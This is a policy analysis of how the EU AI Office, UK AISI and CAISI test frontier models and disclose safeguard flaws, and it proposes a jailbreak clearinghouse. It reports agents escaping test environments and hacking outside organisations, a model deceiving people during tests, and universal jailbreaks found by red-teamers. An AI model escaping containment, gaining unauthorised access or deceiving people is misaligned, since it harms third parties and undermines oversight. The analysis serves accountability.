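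The Commission can make a developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions and training its next model to pass them. But the developer also can't see the flaws until the testers report them, whereas OpenAI and UK AISI discussed flaws regularly. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for telling the developer about a flaw.

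Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The developer can offer its own commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission can also order a recall, but this would achieve little for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The American government achieved something similar with its export-control order against Claude Fable 5, but it had to use a law about foreign nationals. The European power is better suited to dealing with a dangerous flaw because it applies to the model itself.

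Ordinary proceedings are slower and give the developer at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the evidence, though its outside lawyers and experts may see some documents that its employees cannot. A developer that fails the NSA's classified benchmark has no comparable right.

### Who would test, and what they could reveal

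The AI Office does not appear to have announced any model flaw that it found itself, and no developer has publicly credited it with finding one. The EU took part in the international network's 2025 joint tests of agents, but no developer is known to have fixed anything as a result.

The Office can bring in outside testers. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can invite experts to apply, keep a standing list, buy testing through ordinary public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The panel's sixty part-time members give useful advice, but they are not a substitute for a permanent team like UK AISI's. They also work on matters such as model classification and market surveillance, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

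When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the most experienced red-teamers do work for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic helped to pay for Gray Swan's first contest, and Irregular has run tests on OpenAI's models. The rule does not automatically exclude such firms, but a developer could object to their appointment. The Commission may therefore have to choose between more independent testers and more experienced ones.

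Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The outside experts must commit to the same confidentiality and maintain adequate security. These rules should reassure a developer that has to hand over its weights, but they also limit what the public will learn.

In formal proceedings, the Commission can disclose information that a company calls confidential if the Commission finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, after which the Commission can still decide to publish. UK AISI's publication policy has no equivalent procedure. However, the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish its test results, so a compulsory evaluation could remain as private as a voluntary one.

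### The first requests

The first reports of the Commission using its powers came in September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers. She said the Commission had not written to all developers because it had already been in close contact with some.

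In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The formal requests covered security, including whether the developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

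Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by then.

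The Commission can already request information, evaluate models and ask for fixes without opening proceedings, so opening them would mainly mean that it was seriously considering a fine.

Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test after guessing login details. Bloomberg's report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, though the Commission may have sent Google questions too. If the Commission fined those two companies and ignored Google for doing much the same thing, it would need to explain why.

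### The research exemption

The main legal obstacle to a fine is Article 2(8). An analysis of the Act by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, quotes it as exempting "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

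Together these provisions give the companies a defence. If an agent that broke out was running on an unreleased model, the test was exempt research and Article 55 did not yet cover the model, so the company had no duty under the Act to assess the risk of the test or report what happened. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the German think tank cep, that the hack probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason, though he calls it the most consequential AI security incident to date.

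Lawmakers reasonably wanted the exemption to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening products that nobody was using yet, as a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. But their reasoning assumes that an experiment mainly affects the people who run it.

Suppose the publisher of detective novels is testing a new chatbot that no reader has used, and the chatbot breaks into a rival publisher's archive. The rival loses as much as it would have if the break-in had happened after the launch. If the exemption applies, the AI Act doesn't cover the break-in, though other laws, such as those against hacking, still do.

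The Commission could argue that the exemption had already ended because the developer was using the model internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market when its developer builds it into its own system. It makes an exception for purely internal uses, but never for a model with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external.

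In the example, this argument would work if the publisher's editors were already using the new chatbot to proofread manuscripts, but not if the chatbot had only been tested. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore depend on what their staff were doing with the models at the time.

The last part of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, according to the consultancy DATUREX's copy of the law. This supports a weaker argument, that the exemption doesn't cover a test in which an agent hacks a real company, because the hack takes place in the real world. The argument is weaker because the phrase more naturally describes a trial that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside it.

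The Commission's best argument probably concerns the risk assessment. Under Article 55, a developer must assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can ask whether the developer took account of what happened during building and testing. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources made a similar point, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would not cover a model that the developer never released or used for its own work.

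The dates cause another problem, because both companies disclosed their incidents in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could object to a fine for what they did before 2 August. The Commission could probably overcome that objection by basing the fine on a failure that continued after that date, such as an uncorrected risk assessment, or on a misleading answer to its requests.

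The exemption probably protects some tests of unreleased models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. If he is right, the Commission could win this case and still need a change in the law. A narrow amendment would be enough. Developers could still experiment freely, but they would have to report any test in which a model harmed an outsider's systems or gained access to them.

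### Proposals in Britain and the United States

In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give UK AISI more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill, and in autumn 2026 UK AISI still depended on developers' consent.

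In the United States, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law, but the centre could still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in a government testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would run the programme, so the bill would not give CAISI the power to require testing. Trump's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

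### Would compulsion make developers less open?

The usual objection to legal powers is that they make companies guarded. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, and an engineer's note that a classifier has a serious weakness could be used as evidence. A cautious lawyer might advise staff to write fewer such notes and answer only the questions they receive. The Commission can demand every existing document, but it can't easily make an engineer volunteer a suspicion she hasn't written down. UK AISI and CAISI benefited from this kind of voluntary help in 2025, when Anthropic told them about vulnerabilities it already knew of.

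The first European case offers some support for the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been generous with the institutes, yet the AI Office found the documents they volunteered inadequate. But the comparison is unfair, because the Office was asking about embarrassing incidents, while the institutes were helping to improve products. The companies might have been just as reticent with UK AISI about such incidents. Their inadequate answers are also a good reason for the Office to have the power to demand better ones.

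Compulsion can also make companies more forthcoming. After the export-control order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important models. The AI Act encourages cooperation more gently. Developers in close dialogue with the Commission avoided its first formal requests, and the Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

The case against relying on consent is stronger, because a company has already withheld a model from testing. UK AISI found serious weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards and then had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the institute had no power to require access.

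However, copying the AI Act might not solve this problem. The Commission's right to evaluate a model probably begins only when the developer releases it or uses it internally, so the Commission might not have got Mythos 5.1 any earlier than the developer's customers did. A British or American law would have to explicitly require access before release, so that developers could no longer refuse the test. It could also keep testers separate from the officials who impose fines, and bar those officials from using what developers tell the testers in confidence. Engineers would then have less reason to keep quiet about a flaw.

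## What access gives the institutes and what it costs them

UK AISI and CAISI have no legal right to test a model before its release, though a law could one day give them one. For now they depend on agreements with developers, and the terms that matter most for their independence are unpublished.

### What the agreements promise

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company promised access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding.

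CAISI's May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had a different emphasis from the 2024 announcement. NIST wrote that the agreements would help the government understand international competition in AI, and that evaluators from other agencies could take part in the tests. It did not mention Britain. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had also changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so the 2024 announcement is no longer a reliable guide to the terms, even for those two companies.

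NIST does not appear to have published any of the five agreements. Its announcements don't cover what the testers must keep confidential, whether a developer can review a report before publication, or how either side can withdraw.

The British government has published its memoranda with developers, but they contain little about testing. The first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), continued Anthropic's research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to work on the same subjects. That work "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with UK AISI, but OpenAI did not promise access to any model.

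Google went further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), promising UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It doesn't define "priority", which could mean access before release or only access ahead of other outsiders.

The OpenAI and Google memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Neither contains rules on the confidentiality of test results, review before publication or notice of withdrawal. But both leave room for separate binding agreements, which may contain such rules. OpenAI is unlikely to have given UK AISI its unreleased safeguards without some kind of confidentiality agreement.

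Anthropic says it gives outside testers access through its API, so the model's weights stay with the company. It also says it does not store the content of eligible tests, which helps an institute keep its test questions secret, but it doesn't explain which tests are eligible.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who granted access | Depth of access | Who announced it first | Speed of the fix | What the public learned |
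|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 (CAISI) | OpenAI | Early version, then the released product | OpenAI | One business day | Outline of the attack and its success rate |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 (UK AISI) | OpenAI | Helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards, the monitor's reasoning | OpenAI | Varied; one jailbreak was still open at GPT-5's launch | Kinds of flaw and rough numbers |
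| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 (both institutes) | Anthropic | Unprotected models, prototypes, classifier scores | Anthropic | No dates; one flaw led to a redesign | Five kinds of flaw |
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2025 (both institutes as judges) | Developers, through Gray Swan | Participants could only send prompts to unnamed models | Gray Swan | No fixes reported | Success rates, with seven models unnamed |
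| Nuclear classifier, 2025 (NNSA) | Anthropic | A year of tests in a secure environment | Anthropic | No flaws reported | The classifier's test scores |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, 2026 (UK AISI) | Anthropic and OpenAI | A customer's view, but without account bans | UK AISI | Unfinished after at least six weeks | The method, without the code |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 (UK AISI) | OpenAI | Safeguards before release, but a faulty version for the retest | OpenAI | Changed before release, but UK AISI could not confirm the fix | Time needed and the missing retest |
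| GPT-5.6, 2026 (UK AISI) | OpenAI | The monitor's reasoning and the exact policy | OpenAI | Several rounds of repair before launch | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Fable 5, UK AISI's jailbreak, 2026 | Anthropic | Launch version of the safeguards, for a short time | Anthropic | No fix reported | Interim results |
| Fable 5, repair of Amazon's jailbreak, 2026 (CAISI) | Anthropic, under an export-control order | Old and new safeguards | Anthropic | About three weeks | Anthropic's figures and its account of CAISI's opinion |
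| Kimi K3, 2026 (both institutes) | No known agreement | Apparently a hosted version, with selected tests | UK AISI and CAISI | No fix reported | Scores, and that the safeguards did not stop hacking tasks |
| July incident, 2026 (UK AISI) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Models without their cyber classifiers | UK AISI | Tests stopped within about an hour; no simple patch | All 19 actions and UK AISI's mistakes |

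Developers gave the first public account in eight of these twelve cases, and the institutes did so in three. One of the three, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, required little beyond what an ordinary customer has. Another concerned Kimi K3, whose developer has no known agreement with the institutes. The third, the July incident, was UK AISI's own failure. In these twelve cases, no institute was the first to reveal a safeguard flaw that it had found through deep access.

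An institute may have good reasons to let the company that repaired a flaw announce it. But the table can only include flaws that somebody chose to announce, so outsiders would not know about a flaw that CAISI and a developer both kept quiet.

The European AI Office is missing from the table because it has not announced any flaws. FAR.AI has tested released models on the Office's behalf, according to the AI Frontiers biography of Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI.

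### Late, partial and refused access

UK AISI had trouble getting access to models from the start. As of spring 2024, neither OpenAI nor Meta had let it test their upcoming models, according to four people close to the matter. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic had not allowed pre-release tests either, but by August it had shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with UK AISI before the model's launch, MeriTalk reported.

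Partial access is harder to spot, because a developer can truthfully describe it as cooperation. OpenAI let UK AISI attack GPT-5.5, but then supplied a version that didn't allow the institute to check the repairs. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Fable 5's safeguards so late that the institute was still testing them when the model came out.

The clearest refusal is Anthropic's decision not to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials worried the decision was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro found no confirmed explanation from Anthropic.

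The secret American testing framework may explain the refusal if it restricts sharing with foreign governments, or Anthropic may have been short of time. UK AISI was still using Mythos 5 in late July, so the refusal probably came after that model deceived real people during the institute's tests. A developer could reasonably want better controls before sharing the successor. The public evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations. The break in access was incomplete, since the institute's October study included results for Mythos 5.1.

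### How dependence could weaken the institutes

A developer decides much of a test before it starts, including which version of the model the testers get, when they get it and which safeguards are on. Sometimes, as with OpenAI, the developer also decides which harmful requests the testers try.

Developers can shape what the public hears about an institute's findings. When CAISI mentioned its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, it sent readers to the companies' websites for the details (NIST, 2025). The companies therefore chose which findings to describe and which figures to give, and Anthropic gave hardly any figures.

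Developers can also stop cooperating. Testers know that access to the next model depends on the company's goodwill, so they might soften a report even if nobody threatens to withdraw access or asks for changes. This would be nearly impossible for outsiders to detect, because they wouldn't see the harsher draft.

The British memoranda add some commercial pressure because they combine testing with economic policy. Google's also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and priority access to its research tools for British scientists. OpenAI's covers the company's possible role in AI Growth Zones, a government programme for AI infrastructure. The Google memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company when it competes for contracts. This is a sensible protection, but a minister who hopes for a new data centre might still not welcome a critical test report.

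Google DeepMind also has a research agreement with UK AISI that provides for shared data and joint publications, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Its first topics are AI's effects on the economy and the monitoring of models' reasoning, so it doesn't directly conflict with attacking Google's safeguards. The two had already worked together for two years, including on testing models, yet none of the twelve cases above is a private test of Google's safeguards. Google may have had fewer serious flaws, or it and the institute may have publicised them less.

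### What the institutes gain

The institutes would have found less without deep access. UK AISI was the only group of testers known to have got past every layer of GPT-5's biological safeguards and still received good answers. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needed little inside information, depended on the companies not banning the institute's accounts. Access also helps with fixing flaws, because testers without it can usually report only that a monitor failed, not why.

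UK AISI has published attacks on its partners' products without losing their cooperation. After it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026, OpenAI gave it GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to test, and Anthropic gave it Fable 5. Anthropic also discussed the July incident with the institute's researchers while both teams were preparing their analyses. The refusal of Mythos 5.1 came later, but nobody has publicly linked it to anything the institute published.

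This record is weak evidence that developers tolerate criticism. UK AISI had warned both companies about Boundary Point Jailbreaking and withheld the working details, and it usually lets the developer make the first announcement. Cooperation would also continue if the institute had learned how much criticism developers would accept and stayed within that limit. A better test would be a damaging report that a developer had asked the institute not to publish, but no such dispute is publicly known.

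Developers have reasons to cooperate, since outside tests find flaws before criminals do and make the companies' safety claims more credible. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The company may want a more capable examiner, or prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

The institutes' dependence on developers seems to harm public knowledge of model flaws more than it hinders fixing them. The companies want to hear about flaws and have fixed many of them, but they have much less reason to want an independent public account.

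### Dependence on ministers

The largest known loss of public information came when White House officials stopped CAISI's reports in June 2026. Nobody has reported that a company asked them to. A legal right to test every model would not have prevented this, because officials could still have told CAISI not to publish its results.

UK AISI is vulnerable in the same way, although no minister is known to have suppressed its findings. A procurement notice on Find a Tender, the British government's contracts website, lists it as a directorate within DSIT, where it was based before moving to the Cabinet Office. It was therefore part of the ministry, not a separate public body. The science secretary signed the Google memorandum on behalf of the Crown, and the institute is not a party to it.

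The effects of closeness to ministers and to companies can also combine. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft of the American testing framework, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The White House chose not to release the framework, although it was not classified, so three of the companies it covers were able to influence rules that the public can't read.

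The nonprofit Protect Democracy argued in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) that without these records the public can't tell whether officials treat companies according to the law or according to political and financial interests. It offered no evidence that any company had bought better treatment. According to the group's court filing, the National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days (Protect Democracy (2026)).

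### Publication rules and guaranteed access

Fixed publication rules would be the easiest remedy. An institute could announce that it will publish a short statement 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the developer has fixed it. The institute would leave out the details of how to exploit the flaw, as UK AISI already does. It could also list the models it had requested but not received, or received too late.

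The main advantage is that publishing would stop being a hostile act. If every developer knows the rules in advance, a tester doesn't have to decide whether a report is worth annoying the company. Some developers might refuse to sign, but a public list of refusals would make that less attractive. Ministers could still cancel the rules, so only a law could restrain them, for example by requiring officials to give written reasons whenever they hold a report back.

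A government without the EU's statutory powers could press for guaranteed access by refusing to buy from developers that don't allow testing. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck said in CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* that it was unresolved whether Congress would link pre-release review to government contracts, export approvals or both. A link to contracts would give CAISI influence only over companies that want federal business. The British government has given up this kind of pressure on Google, at least under the memorandum.

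Governments can also use contracts to apply political pressure. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. Any link between testing and contracts would therefore need published conditions that apply equally to every developer.

The administration has so far preferred promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Associated Press reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will depend on them at least as much as the institutes do.

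### The proposed clearinghouse

In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave propose moving part of the work to an organisation independent of any one developer. Their evidence comes mostly from outside researchers' attempts to report jailbreaks. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways for reporting them, and that both require a confidentiality agreement for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons.

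Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is also unclear whether a participant who reports a flaw to one developer and signs its agreement may warn other developers whose models have the same flaw.

It is reasonable to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, and some secrecy may be justified afterwards because a variant could still work on another model. An indefinite ban on publishing even a general description is much harder to defend.

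Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, using criteria they don't publish. In Gleave's experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, and they alone decide when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

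These experiences don't show how often reports fail, and a company might fix a flaw without answering the person who found it. Gleave also has a stake, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. The wording of the confidentiality agreements is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on either man's experience.

The clearinghouse would do four things:

- accept reports on released models all year from researchers it has vetted
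- grade them on a common scale, with help from outside specialists
- warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the developers a limited time to make repairs
- help the finder publish and get paid, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of flaws in ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers can still ignore the reports.

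The institutes would still need to test models before release, because the clearinghouse would handle only models already in use. But its statistics would let the public compare developers even if a minister stopped an institute from publishing.

Under the proposal, participating developers would pay for the bounties, so a company that disliked its statistics could withdraw its money. Having several funders would reduce this risk but not remove it. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for most of the leading models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

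Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest changes that developers could make without waiting for a new organisation. Developers could publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and allow bounty participants to report findings to government bodies. The last change is probably the most valuable to UK AISI and CAISI, because they would get findings about a company's models without having to ask the company for access.
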